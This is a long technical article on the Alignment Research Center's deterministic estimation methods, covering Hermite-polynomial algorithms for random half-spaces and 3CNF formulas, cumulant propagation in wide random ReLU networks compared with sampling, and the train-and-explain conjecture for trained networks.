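ARC found it "pretty tricky" to get this down to 1/ε², and did so by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials. In one variable, the first few are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The product of any two different ones averages to zero over a Gaussian input, so each coefficient can be chosen independently. Dropping all terms above degree d therefore gives the best approximation of that degree.

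The multiplication by h_t also has to be fast. It can be, because h_t depends on x only through the single number v_t·x. For d = 2, write the current polynomial as

a + b·x + ½ Σ C_ij(x_i x_j − δ_ij),

where a is a number, b is a vector of 100 numbers, C is a symmetric 100 × 100 table, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the half-space of a vector v and dropping everything above degree 2 gives the new coefficients

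a′ = a/2 + φ(b·v)

b′ = b/2 + φCv + φ(a − ½ v·Cv)v

C′ = C/2 + φ(bvᵀ + vbᵀ) − φ(b·v)vvᵀ,

where bvᵀ is the table with b_i v_j in row i and column j. The expensive parts are multiplying C by v and filling in the new table. Together they take about 30,000 multiplications per half-space, compared with a million for sampling. After the last half-space, the answer is the current value of a, because all the other terms average zero.

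The stated running time for general d is O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²), which replaces the factor of n in sampling's running time with (log 1/ε)². The algorithm is slower than sampling only when 1/ε is greater than about 2^√n. For n = 100 this limit is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which corresponds to about a million samples. For n = 10,000 it is 2¹⁰⁰, far beyond any practical accuracy. These figures ignore constant factors, so the real limits could be different. ARC is mainly interested in values of 1/ε that grow as a fixed power of n, and these stay below the limit once n is large.

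### Why such a low degree is enough

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains why such crude polynomials give good estimates by splitting the product in two. After i steps, the head g is the product of the i half-spaces so far, and the tail f is the product of the rest. The final answer is the average of f(x)g(x), so the simplified version of g only needs to have nearly the same average product with f as g does, even if it doesn't resemble g.

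The tail is random and its distribution has no preferred direction, which limits how much it can overlap with the parts of g that the algorithm drops. On the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, the functions of degree exactly 3 form a space with 171,600 dimensions. By symmetry, the tail is on average spread evenly over these dimensions, so none accounts for more than 1/171,600 of the tail's average square. The spaces for higher degrees have even more dimensions.

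The average squares of g and f are about 2⁻ⁱ and 2^(i−k), so dropping everything above degree 2 in one step causes a mean squared error of at most about 2⁻ᵏ/171,600. With 10,000 samples, the mean squared error is about 2⁻ᵏ/10,000, roughly seventeen times that bound. The errors from the k steps accumulate, so a full proof also has to bound their total.

The same count explains the rule for choosing d. The space of functions of degree d + 1 has about nᵈ⁺¹/(d + 1)! dimensions, and nᵈ⁺¹ is greater than 1/ε² because d is the largest degree that fits the budget. Dropping these functions therefore causes an error of about ε² or less, ignoring the factor of (d + 1)!.

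The method for other random products is to average f(x)f(y) over the random tail and find the eigenfunctions of the resulting kernel, which are the independent patterns that make up the tail. The algorithm keeps the part of g that lies along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue it leaves out determines the worst possible mean squared error.

In 2025 ARC described its half-space algorithm as competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. In a more cautious 2026 post, ARC claimed that the algorithm roughly matches or outperforms sampling, up to logarithmic factors. The post includes no measured errors or running times. ARC released the details as internal notes and may publish a paper later.

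At this tolerance and with n = 100, such measurements would be a meaningful test only with fewer than 14 half-spaces. With 14, p averages 1/16,384, and an estimator that always returns 0 already has a lower mean squared error than an estimate from 10,000 samples.

### Random 3CNF formulas

A random 3CNF formula is also a product of simple random functions, one for each clause. Write 1 for true and −1 for false. The clause (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) is false only when all three variables are −1, so it equals

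1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)/8 = 7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/8 − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/8 + x₁x₂x₃/8.

Products of distinct variables, such as x₁x₂, here replace the Hermite polynomials. Each of these products averages zero over random assignments, as does the result of multiplying any two different ones.

For the two-clause formula from the second section, (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND ((NOT x₁) OR x₄ OR x₅), multiplying the polynomials produces the same correction for x₁ as Neyman's method. The constants multiply to the default estimate of 49/64. The variable x₁ has the coefficient 1/8 in the first clause and −1/8 in the second. Adding the product of these coefficients, −1/64, to the default estimate gives the exact value, 48/64.

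The symmetry here has two parts. Renaming the variables doesn't change the distribution of random formulas, and neither does swapping true and false for any one variable. The random negations make the tail's coefficients uncorrelated with each other, and the renaming makes all products of the same degree equally important on average. With 100 variables there are 161,700 products of degree 3, so each matters very little, as with the half-spaces. (Products of nearly all the variables are few in number again, so they need a separate bound.)

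Sampling is harder to beat on this problem than on the half-space problem, because checking a clause takes at most three lookups, while each dot product took 100 multiplications. With 10,000 samples, sampling needs at most 30,000 lookups per clause. A polynomial of degree 2 has 5,051 coefficients, so multiplying it by the eight terms of a clause takes up to about 40,000 multiplications.

ARC's notes derive the algorithm from a general framework based on Gelfand pairs, a concept from representation theory. In a Gelfand pair, the symmetries alone determine which patterns to use, so there is no need to work them out separately for each random function. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an earlier set of personal notes on this work, says ARC was confident of a proof for random 3CNF formulas but had not yet written it down, and that the proof might hold only up to logarithmic factors. These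 personal notes include a warning that they contain major errors.

A second ARC method, based on simulating random walks, also handles random 3CNF formulas and needs less randomness. It applies to products of functions that each have only a few nonzero coefficients of the kind shown above. The coefficients can have any size, as long as their signs are random.

### Permanents of random matrices

The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. Dividing the sum by n! gives the average product, which random sampling can estimate. ARC's 2025 announcement listed permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1 among the problems its generalised half-space method had solved. According to the 2026 post on random products, matching sampling on these permanents is trivial.

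Any two of the n! products are uncorrelated. Each product is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two different products use different entries in at least two rows. Those entries are independent and average zero. The average of all n! products therefore has a mean square of exactly 1/n!. For n = 10 there are 3,628,800 products, so an estimate of 0 for their average is typically off by about 0.0005, while an estimate from 10,000 samples is typically off by 0.01. As with the Liouville function, an estimator with more time can calculate some of the products and count the rest as 0.

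Matrices with random entries of 0 and 1 are harder. Two products that share an entry are now positively correlated, since both are 0 if that entry is 0. The symmetry also doesn't quite fit the theory of Gelfand pairs. ARC has a deduction–projection method for these permanents, but says it is further behind sampling than ARC's other methods are.

There are better sampling methods for such matrices, and *Approximating the Permanent* (Rasmussen, 1992) gives a very simple one. In each row in turn, it picks a random 1 from the columns not yet used, then multiplies together the number of 1s it could choose from in each row. If a row has none left, the result is 0. The expected value of the result is exactly the permanent, and for almost all 0–1 matrices the method gives a good approximation in polynomial time.

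Its worst case is very bad. For a matrix with 1s on and above the diagonal and 0s below, whose permanent is 1, the method returns n! with probability 1/n! and 0 otherwise, so for n = 20 it would almost always return 0. Harviainen, Röyskö and Koivisto use a more elaborate sampling method for matrices with nonnegative entries, and also analyse its expected running time on random 0–1 matrices. A deductive method that matched plain sampling would still have to be compared with these methods.

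### Why this doesn't contradict the hardness of counting

Exactly counting the satisfying assignments of a 3CNF formula is #P-hard, and so is exactly computing a permanent, but an estimator can match sampling at every tolerance without counting quickly. To tell apart two formulas whose counts differ by one, it must estimate the acceptance probability to within 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. At that tolerance, the estimator is allowed the time of 1/ε² runs, which is more than 4ⁿ runs and enough to try all 2ⁿ assignments many times over.

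At larger tolerances, sampling works on every formula, so #P-hardness is not an obstacle. The difficulty is doing without randomness. A proof that some deterministic polynomial-time algorithm achieves a small additive error on every boolean circuit would prove P = BPP, meaning that randomness gives polynomial-time algorithms no essential advantage on yes-or-no questions. Most complexity theorists believe that P = BPP, but nobody knows how to prove it.

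ARC's algorithms avoid that problem because their error is averaged over random instances. If v₂ = −v₁, so that ρ = −1, the two half-spaces share only a boundary and the true probability is 0. The degree-2 polynomial gives ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, while every sample gives 0. Someone who could choose the vectors could therefore make the algorithm less accurate than sampling. But for random vectors in 100 dimensions, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so ρ = −1 would be ten standard deviations from the mean.

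The average-case algorithms need the tolerance for error as well as random instances, because exact answers can be hard to compute even when the instances are random. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that computing permanents of random matrices modulo a large prime is as hard as computing them for all matrices. Adding multiples of a random matrix to a given n × n matrix produces matrices that are each random, and the permanents of n + 1 of them determine the permanent of the original.

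The tolerance also limits how useful an estimate is. A random formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, so 0 is an excellent estimate of its acceptance probability. But 0 would be nearly as good an estimate if the formula had one satisfying assignment, so it doesn't help decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Estimating the number of satisfying assignments of a large formula is a separate problem when they are a tiny fraction of all assignments. In *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited*, Chatterjee, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2025) prove that an expression from statistical physics gives this number for random formulas with k literals per clause. Their proof applies when the ratio of clauses to variables is below a threshold whose exact value is still unknown for every k ≥ 3. The expression depends on that ratio and describes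 typical random formulas, while ARC's algorithm reads the clauses of the particular formula it is given.

O'Donnell (2022) and his co-authors study a deterministic approach that aims at worst-case accuracy. It uses a small set of bit strings as test points, meant to give nearly the right volume for every intersection of m half-spaces, even if someone chose the half-spaces maliciously. But the method treats its test points as representative of all the others, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimators forbids.

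### Where the method stops

The half-space algorithm relies on all directions being equally likely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also considers vectors v₁, …, v_k drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. ARC believes that, apart from some details, it has solved the case Σ = aI + bμμᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and a and b are numbers. In this case, only the direction of μ is special. ARC has no solution for arbitrary Σ.

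Suppose, as an extreme case, that the vectors have 100 coordinates but all lie in the same 10-dimensional subspace. The relevant functions of degree 3 then span 210 dimensions instead of 171,600, so the bound on the error from dropping them rises to 2⁻ᵏ/210. This is too large to guarantee matching the accuracy of 10,000 samples. The rule nᵈ ≤ 1/ε² should use n = 10, which gives d = 4. For a general Σ, importance can vary gradually across directions, and an estimator would have to determine which patterns to keep and still compute the projection within the computational limit.

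Random formulas have the same limitation. According to *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, ARC wanted to study formulas in which some variables are more common than others, or in which negated variables outnumber plain ones. One ARC researcher suspected that a sufficiently strange distribution would require an argument, because a formula might hide its structure the way an obfuscated program does. The notes express doubt about this reasoning.

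ARC has also not solved the problem for learned half-spaces, where an algorithm trains the vectors to minimise some loss. Training could push pairs of vectors towards opposite directions, which almost never happens by chance, and the low-degree polynomials handle such pairs badly. ARC asks whether an estimator could use an argument built up during training, but thinks half-spaces may be simple enough to need no argument even when they are learned.

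## How does the cost grow with accuracy, width and depth in random neural networks?

The half-space problem concerns a single layer of neurons. For networks with several layers, Wu and colleagues provide the most complete analysis so far of how much computation a deductive estimate requires. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values at each layer with a set of summary statistics and calculates them from those of the previous layer. It estimates the average output without running the network on any input.

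Christiano and colleagues first described the basic method in 2022, for arithmetic circuits. The covariance calculation for the three-bit circuit in the first section is a small example. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the new accuracy to several refinements, which ARC found only after it set out to beat sampling.

### One network, many inputs

The network is a multilayer perceptron, as in the first section, with n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each and n outputs. It applies ReLU at each hidden layer but not at the output. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice for initializing networks before training because it keeps the outputs about the same size at any width. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs, given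 the weights of one network.

For a particular network, the average output is usually far from zero, although averaging over the weights as well would give exactly zero, because the weights in the last table are as likely to be negative as positive. We can calculate the typical size of a network's average when there is a single hidden layer. The input to each hidden neuron is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance equal to the sum of n squared weights, or about 2. The neuron's output after ReLU averages σ/√(2π), where σ is the standard deviation of its input, or about 0.56. Each output of the network is a sum of n such values multiplied by weights of variance 2/n, so its average varies from network to network with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.56²), or about 0.8.

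Multiplying the n averages by the last table of weights gives the exact answer for one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the second layer receives sums of ReLU outputs. These sums are not exactly Gaussian, and no comparably simple formula gives the answer. Cumulant propagation instead approximates the distribution of these sums.

### Which statistics matter in a wide network?

The summary statistics are cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher ones follow from a rule that expresses the average of a product as a sum over all ways of grouping its factors. For three quantities, with κ standing for a cumulant, the rule is

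E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term is the part that the means and covariances don't account for. All cumulants of order three and above are zero for Gaussian variables, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

In a wide network, these higher cumulants are small because the input to a neuron is a weighted sum of n values, and a sum of many small random terms is close to Gaussian. The covariances between different neurons are small too. In the first layer, the covariance of two neurons' inputs is a sum of n products of weights, each about 2/n in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The products mostly cancel, so their sum is about 2/√n in size. The variances are about 2, so the correlation is about 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256.

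Wu and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for every layer and every order, assuming that the activation functions are polynomials. The mean square of a cumulant of order r is at most about n¹⁻ʳ, or n²⁻ʳ if every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times. The following table omits constant factors, and i, j, k and l are different neurons.

| Cumulant | Mean square | Typical size for n = 256 |
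|---|---|---|
| i, i (a variance) | 1 | 1 |
| i, j (a covariance) | 1/n | 1/16 |
| i, j, k | 1/n² | 1/256 |
| i, i, j, j | 1/n² | 1/256 |
| i, j, k, l | 1/n³ | 1/4,096 |

The algorithm tracks all cumulants up to a chosen maximum order K. For even K, everything it leaves out has a mean square of about 1/nᴷ or less, so the final estimate has a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ.

For odd K, some cumulants of order K + 1 are too large to ignore. For K = 1, these are the variances. Apart from a small contribution from the covariances, the variance of a neuron's input is the sum of the previous layer's variances, each multiplied by a squared weight. The squared weights average 2/n and are unrelated to the variances, so the result depends almost entirely on the sum of the variances. The algorithm therefore tracks that sum, one additional number, instead of the individual variances. For K = 3, the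 additional number is the sum of all cumulants of the form i, i, j, j, whereas storing every fourth-order cumulant for 256 neurons would take a table with 4.3 billion entries.

### From one layer to the next

If a layer has means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying by the table of weights W gives the next layer's inputs means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. A table of third-order cumulants has three indices, and the algorithm multiplies it by W once along each of them. These multiplications add no error of their own, but each one replaces all nᵏ cumulants of order k with sums of n terms, which takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations. For n = 256, that is 16.8 million operations for covariances and 4.3 billion for third-order cumulants.

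The approximation comes in at the activation function. The algorithm expands this function in Hermite polynomials, which also appeared in the half-space algorithm. Take two Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ. After ReLU, the covariance of the two outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

When ρ = 1/16, the first term is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so the first term gives about 98% of the covariance. In a wider network, ρ is smaller and the first term is more accurate. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps only this term.

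The variance of a single output is the same series with ρ = 1, because a quantity is perfectly correlated with itself. The series is 0.25 + 0.080 + 0.007 + … = 0.341, so keeping only the first term would make the variance 27% too low at every width. We can avoid this error by calculating the variance directly as the average square minus the squared average, which is 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341.

Wu and colleagues generalise this calculation by treating the square, cube and higher powers of each neuron's output as separate quantities. They call the cumulants of these powers power cumulants. The series is then needed only for different neurons, whose correlations are small, and the ordinary cumulants follow from identities such as

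κ(X, X, Y) = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X]Cov(X, Y).

For larger K, the formula for the activation step has many more terms, each corresponding to a diagram that links the neurons through cumulants of their inputs. For example, the third-order cumulant of three outputs has a term with Cov(Z₁, Z₂) × Cov(Z₂, Z₃), where Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are the inputs. Each covariance is about 1/16 for n = 256, so their product is about 1/256, as large as a typical third-order cumulant. ReLU therefore introduces third-order cumulants even when its inputs are Gaussian. The algorithm includes all terms large enough to matter for an error of 1/nᴷ and drops the others.

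### Storing the cumulants as products

Terms like Cov(Z₁, Z₂) × Cov(Z₂, Z₃) also allow a faster version of the algorithm that gives exactly the same estimate. It can store the covariances in an n × n table instead of writing out the n³ products. More generally, Wu and colleagues show that for K ≥ 3, the cumulants of order K have a factorised form that takes up about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers instead of nᴷ. For K = 3, this form consists of three tables with n rows. Multiplying them by W takes about n³ operations, compared with n⁴ for the full set of third-order cumulants.

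However, each layer adds 6n columns to the tables when K = 3, and every later layer has to process all the columns added so far. The total time is therefore proportional to n³L², compared with n⁴L for the basic version, so the factorised version is slower for sufficiently deep networks. Based on the largest terms in the published operation counts for K = 3, it becomes slower at about 27 hidden layers for width 256 and about 8 for width 16.

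### What each factor of accuracy costs

For a fixed number of layers and without constant factors, the costs are as follows.

| K | Mean squared error | Time, basic | Time, factorised | Time for sampling with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

For n = 256 and K = 3, sampling needs n³ (16.8 million) runs to reach a squared error of 1/n³. Each run takes n² (65,536) steps, for a total of n⁵ (1.1 trillion). The basic algorithm takes n⁴ (4.3 billion) steps, which is 256 times fewer than sampling. The factorised version takes n³ (16.8 million), which is 65,536 times fewer than sampling. The experiments show that the constant factors left out of these counts remove most of this advantage.

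Raising K from 3 to 4 makes the factorised version take n times as long and divides its squared error by n. Sampling has the same tradeoff, since n times as many runs also divide the squared error by n. Deduction takes less compute than sampling, by a factor that depends on the width but doesn't keep growing as the tolerance shrinks.

The theorems guarantee smaller gains than the table shows because the tolerance ε can fall between two rows. The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². If ε² is slightly below 1/n, then K must be 2 and the algorithm takes n³ steps. Sampling also takes about n³ steps, since it needs slightly more than n runs. The first theorem therefore guarantees a running time of O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling, which makes the theorem an average-case instance of the matching sampling principle.

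The second theorem applies when ε² is at most of order 1/n² and guarantees a running time of O(n/ε²), a factor of n faster than sampling. The speedup is smallest when ε² is slightly below 1/n². The factorised algorithm then needs K = 3 and takes n³ steps, while sampling takes about n⁴. Both theorems also require ε to shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, because otherwise K and the constant factors would grow with the width.

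Wu and colleagues also describe an "augmented" version that uses the gaps between the rows. It tracks some additional parts of the higher cumulants, chosen because propagating them takes little computation. This lowers the error by a constant factor but takes more computation overall.

### The older methods for means and covariances

With K = 2, the algorithm is a form of covariance propagation, which treats the values at each layer as jointly Gaussian and tracks their means and covariances. Wu and colleagues trace this work to at least 1999, when Frey and Hinton gave formulas for the mean and variance of several activation functions, including ReLU, on Gaussian inputs. In 2018, Gast and Roth propagated means and variances through networks but left out the covariances between neurons. Wright and colleagues added the covariances in 2024, using the series in ρ above. Many of these researchers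 wanted to know how uncertainty about an input affects a network's output.

Fischer and colleagues had already explained in 2022 how to include higher cumulants, but they implemented the method and analysed its error only up to covariances. They also trained small networks this way, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In 2026, Kuang and Lin calculated the covariances exactly instead of cutting off the series. Wu and colleagues find that this hardly reduces the error for wide random networks, because the third-order cumulants that a Gaussian approximation ignores matter more. They contribute a working algorithm for any order and analyse how its error and running time depend on the width.

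### Measured gains

The experiments, published in May 2026, used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran all versions of the algorithm with K from 1 to 4 and averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random networks for each setting. They ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to obtain the true averages. They divided every error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N.

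At width 256, the factorised versions have around 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same number of FLOPs with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times less with four. Sampling's error is inversely proportional to the FLOPs it uses, so sampling would need more FLOPs by the same factors to match their error. With four hidden layers, the best versions had lower error than sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The one that needs the fewest FLOPs, with K = 1, takes about 1.1 million, less than two runs of the network.

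With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The theorems cover any fixed depth, so they imply that a wide enough network would reverse this result, but they don't give the required width.

Increasing the depth L raises both the error and the running time of the factorised algorithm. The error is conjectured to be at most c(L/n)ᴷ, where n is the width and c is an unknown constant that depends on K. In networks of width 256, the measured error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ once L was large. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 8 when K = 3. It would also make the algorithm take up to four times as long. Doubling the depth only doubles the running time of sampling and leaves its error unchanged.

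By a rough calculation, this removes most of the theoretical gain. The largest terms in the operation count for the factorised algorithm with K = 3 are 30n³L² + 39n³L, and one run of the network takes about 2n²(L + 1) FLOPs. With four hidden layers, the algorithm takes about 636n³ FLOPs and a run takes about 10n². At width 256, this reduces the advantage from 65,536 to about 1,000. If the error is (L/n)³ instead of 1/n³, it is 64 times larger, and the advantage falls to about 16. The next table repeats the calculation for other depths at the same width, with the unknown constant c set to 1, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

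| Hidden layers | Rough advantage, K = 3 | Rough advantage, K = 4 | Measured by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 170 | around 1,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2 | worse than sampling at K = 4 |

The algorithm also performed poorly on narrow networks, especially those with many layers, and raising K there sometimes increased the error. The measured error followed the predicted rate only in wide networks, where it closely matched a curve proportional to 1/nᴷ.

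Without either refinement (the power cumulants or the additional sum for odd K), the error stopped falling with width, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. We would expect this from the ReLU example, since a 27% error in every variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

Wu and colleagues also compared their algorithm with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly. This improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did on the shallower networks. They didn't test their algorithm against sampling methods that use the network's weights.

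The results were similar for two other activation functions, tanh and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Since tanh is symmetric about zero, the true averages would all be zero, so the authors added a random constant to the input of each neuron after the first layer. For both functions, they approximated some one-dimensional averages by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points. They concede that this is arguably not a "mechanistic" way to compute an integral and leave the question open.

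### Rare events

Sampling is least useful for rare events, so Wu and colleagues tested these separately. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3. These probabilities varied widely across 205 random seeds, so they grouped the neurons by order of magnitude.

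The factorised algorithm with K = 3 used about as many FLOPs as 5,695 runs of the network. An event with probability 1/569,500 has about a 1% chance of appearing in that many runs, and if it does, the sampling estimate is at least 100 times too high. The root mean squared error of sampling is about 1,000% of the event's probability, while the error of cumulant propagation was under 30% for events this rare.

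The other methods in the comparison were more demanding than plain sampling:

- One used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then calculated how often a Gaussian variable with that mean and variance would exceed 3.
- Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples and corrected the Gaussian calculation for it.
- The last always returned 0, which gives a relative error of 100%.

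For probabilities below 1/5,695, cumulant propagation ranked first, followed by extrapolation with the third cumulant, extrapolation without it, always returning 0, and plain sampling. Cumulant propagation kept its lead down to probabilities of about 0.00000002, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. For even rarer events, no method did much better than returning 0.

The Gaussian method performed about as well with sampled means and variances as with those from cumulant propagation, so most of its error comes from leaving out the higher cumulants. When both methods included the third cumulant, deducing it from the weights gave more accurate results than estimating it from samples.

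### Training on the estimates

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a training algorithm can use it in place of a loss measured on samples. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. Both had four hidden layers, and the loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

To estimate this loss, they treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice and keeps the two halves separate. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariances of the teacher's output A and the student's output B, and the loss follows from

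E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The student trained in this way for 256 steps. For comparison, a second student was trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, using 36 random inputs per step, which takes a similar number of FLOPs. Training on the deductive estimate worked well but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent.

The paper suggests two reasons. First, the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Second, the deductive estimate has no noise but can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors can add up. A loss measured on 36 random inputs is noisy but correct on average, so its errors from different steps partly cancel.

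### FLOPs and running time

All the comparisons above count FLOPs, but the algorithm does less well when measured by running time. Wu and colleagues timed it on Nvidia B200 processors at width 256. It still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller than the FLOP counts suggest. ARC acknowledges that the algorithm often does worse than sampling when compared by time.

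Part of the difference comes from how the FLOPs were counted. A third-order cumulant has the same value whatever the order of its three neurons, so a full table contains most values six times. The existing program calculates every copy, but the published FLOP counts assume an optimised program that avoids this repetition. For the step of the basic algorithm that takes the most computation in a wide network, this reduces the count to 7/18 of the actual number when K = 3 and to 5/32 when K = 4.

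The program also spends most of its time on a small fraction of its operations, which the authors implemented inefficiently in Python. They expect better code to bring the running time closer to the FLOP count. This is plausible, but their paper is inconsistent about how much better code would help. According to the main text, almost all of the FLOPs are in matrix multiplications, which modern processors do very efficiently, but according to an appendix, a large portion are in operations on individual table entries during the activation step, which is described there as a practical weakness.

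### Where the guarantees end

The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU. For a polynomial, the sum over diagrams has finitely many terms. For other functions it has infinitely many, and Wu and colleagues don't expect it to converge at any fixed width, but they do expect the first few terms to give a good approximation that improves as the network gets wider. ReLU poses a further problem because some of its Hermite coefficients become infinite as the variance of a neuron's input approaches zero. A proof would have to show that such small variances are rare enough not to matter. Wu and colleagues believe the theorems extend to nearly all activation functions, and the experiments with ReLU support this, but they haven't completed a proof.

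The lack of convergence also explains why narrow networks remain an open problem. Suppose the width n is 8 and the target error is one in a billion. Sampling reaches this error with about a billion runs. Cumulant propagation would need a very large K, and at a fixed width, adding more terms is not guaranteed to keep reducing the error. Nobody knows whether a deductive method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the tolerance goes to zero.

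The question is also open for very deep networks. If the number of layers L grows in proportion to the width n, L/n stays constant and the conjectured bound on the error no longer shrinks as the network gets larger. The paper suggests that some deductive algorithm could, like sampling, avoid errors that grow with depth, but it doesn't give one.

The theorems also assume that all weights are independent and Gaussian. At each layer, the proof averages over new weights that are independent of those in earlier layers. Wu and colleagues list other weight distributions, including ones with dependent weights, as an open question. The existing proof doesn't cover recurrent networks, for example, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

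ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have now set up a public contest on deeper networks to find improvements on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Entrants receive the weights of a ReLU network and must predict the average output of every hidden neuron within a fixed FLOP budget. They may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. A winning entry would therefore not necessarily show that deduction alone is better than sampling.

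According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks went from 8 layers to 32 on 18 June 2026, while the width stayed at 256. The budget rose from 68 billion to 272 billion FLOPs, and each budget is enough for about 65,000 runs of the corresponding network. With 8 layers, the factorised algorithm with K = 3 takes about 37 billion FLOPs by the published counts, well within the budget. With 32 layers, it takes about 540 billion and the basic version about 460 billion, so both exceed the budget. The conjectured bound on the error with 32 layers is a constant times (32/256)³ = 1/512, while sampling with the whole budget has an error of about 1/65,000.

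## What does it cost to find the argument for a trained network?

The estimators for random half-spaces, formulas and networks need no argument because these instances are purely random and have no structure to point out, but training creates structure. Cumulant propagation, the method that Wu and colleagues use for random networks, starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it. According to ARC, specific higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 175 million groups of four, and training could make any few of them important. An argument that listed those few would let the estimator track them and ignore the rest, much as a short list of pairs was enough for the three-bit circuit.

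ARC compares its plan for finding that list to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case, and ARC has solved part of it. The inductive step would be a method for updating the argument each time training changes the weights.

### The train-and-explain version

The main matching sampling principle promises only that a suitable argument exists. Alignment Research Center concedes that this is of little use if nobody can find the argument, so it also states a "train and explain" version. Here, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. For a neural network, T is usually stochastic gradient descent, and the seed determines the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an argument π. The conjecture has these parts:

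- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
- For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant times as long as T.
- For every tolerance ε, G meets the same conditions as in the main principle, except that its error is an average over seeds as well as contexts.

Because E has the seed, it can repeat the whole training run and inspect every intermediate network. If E takes as long as T, training the network and finding the argument together take twice as long as training alone. The constant in E's time limit has to be the same for all training algorithms. Otherwise every explaining algorithm would meet the limit, because any one training algorithm takes a fixed amount of time and every explaining algorithm takes at most some multiple of that.

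For a random network, T only draws the weights. E then has too little time to compute a useful argument, so an empty argument has to be enough. At the other extreme, T and E both have unlimited computation, so T can pick the worst parameters and E can pick the most helpful argument, which gives the main principle again. ARC expects the conjecture to hold between these extremes too, so that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can find an adequate argument within the same limit.

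Access to the training run can make it easy to find an argument that would otherwise be impractical to find. Suppose T picks two large primes and stores only their product in the network. Ordinary computers have no known efficient way to recover the primes from the product, but E can copy them into the argument when T picks them.

The conjecture also doesn't require E to find every short argument. For example, random 3CNF formulas can have short proofs of unsatisfiability that no known method is guaranteed to find efficiently. If T just draws such a formula at random, E doesn't need the proof, because an estimate of 0 is at least as accurate as sampling.

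### Why might explaining cost no more than training?

The main reason for optimism is that training builds structure gradually, with limited computation. An explaining algorithm that runs alongside training could build the argument just as gradually.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano adds an analogy with the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it could also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search. Christiano describes ARC's research as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He considers this bet much riskier and puts its chances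 at "less than 50-50".

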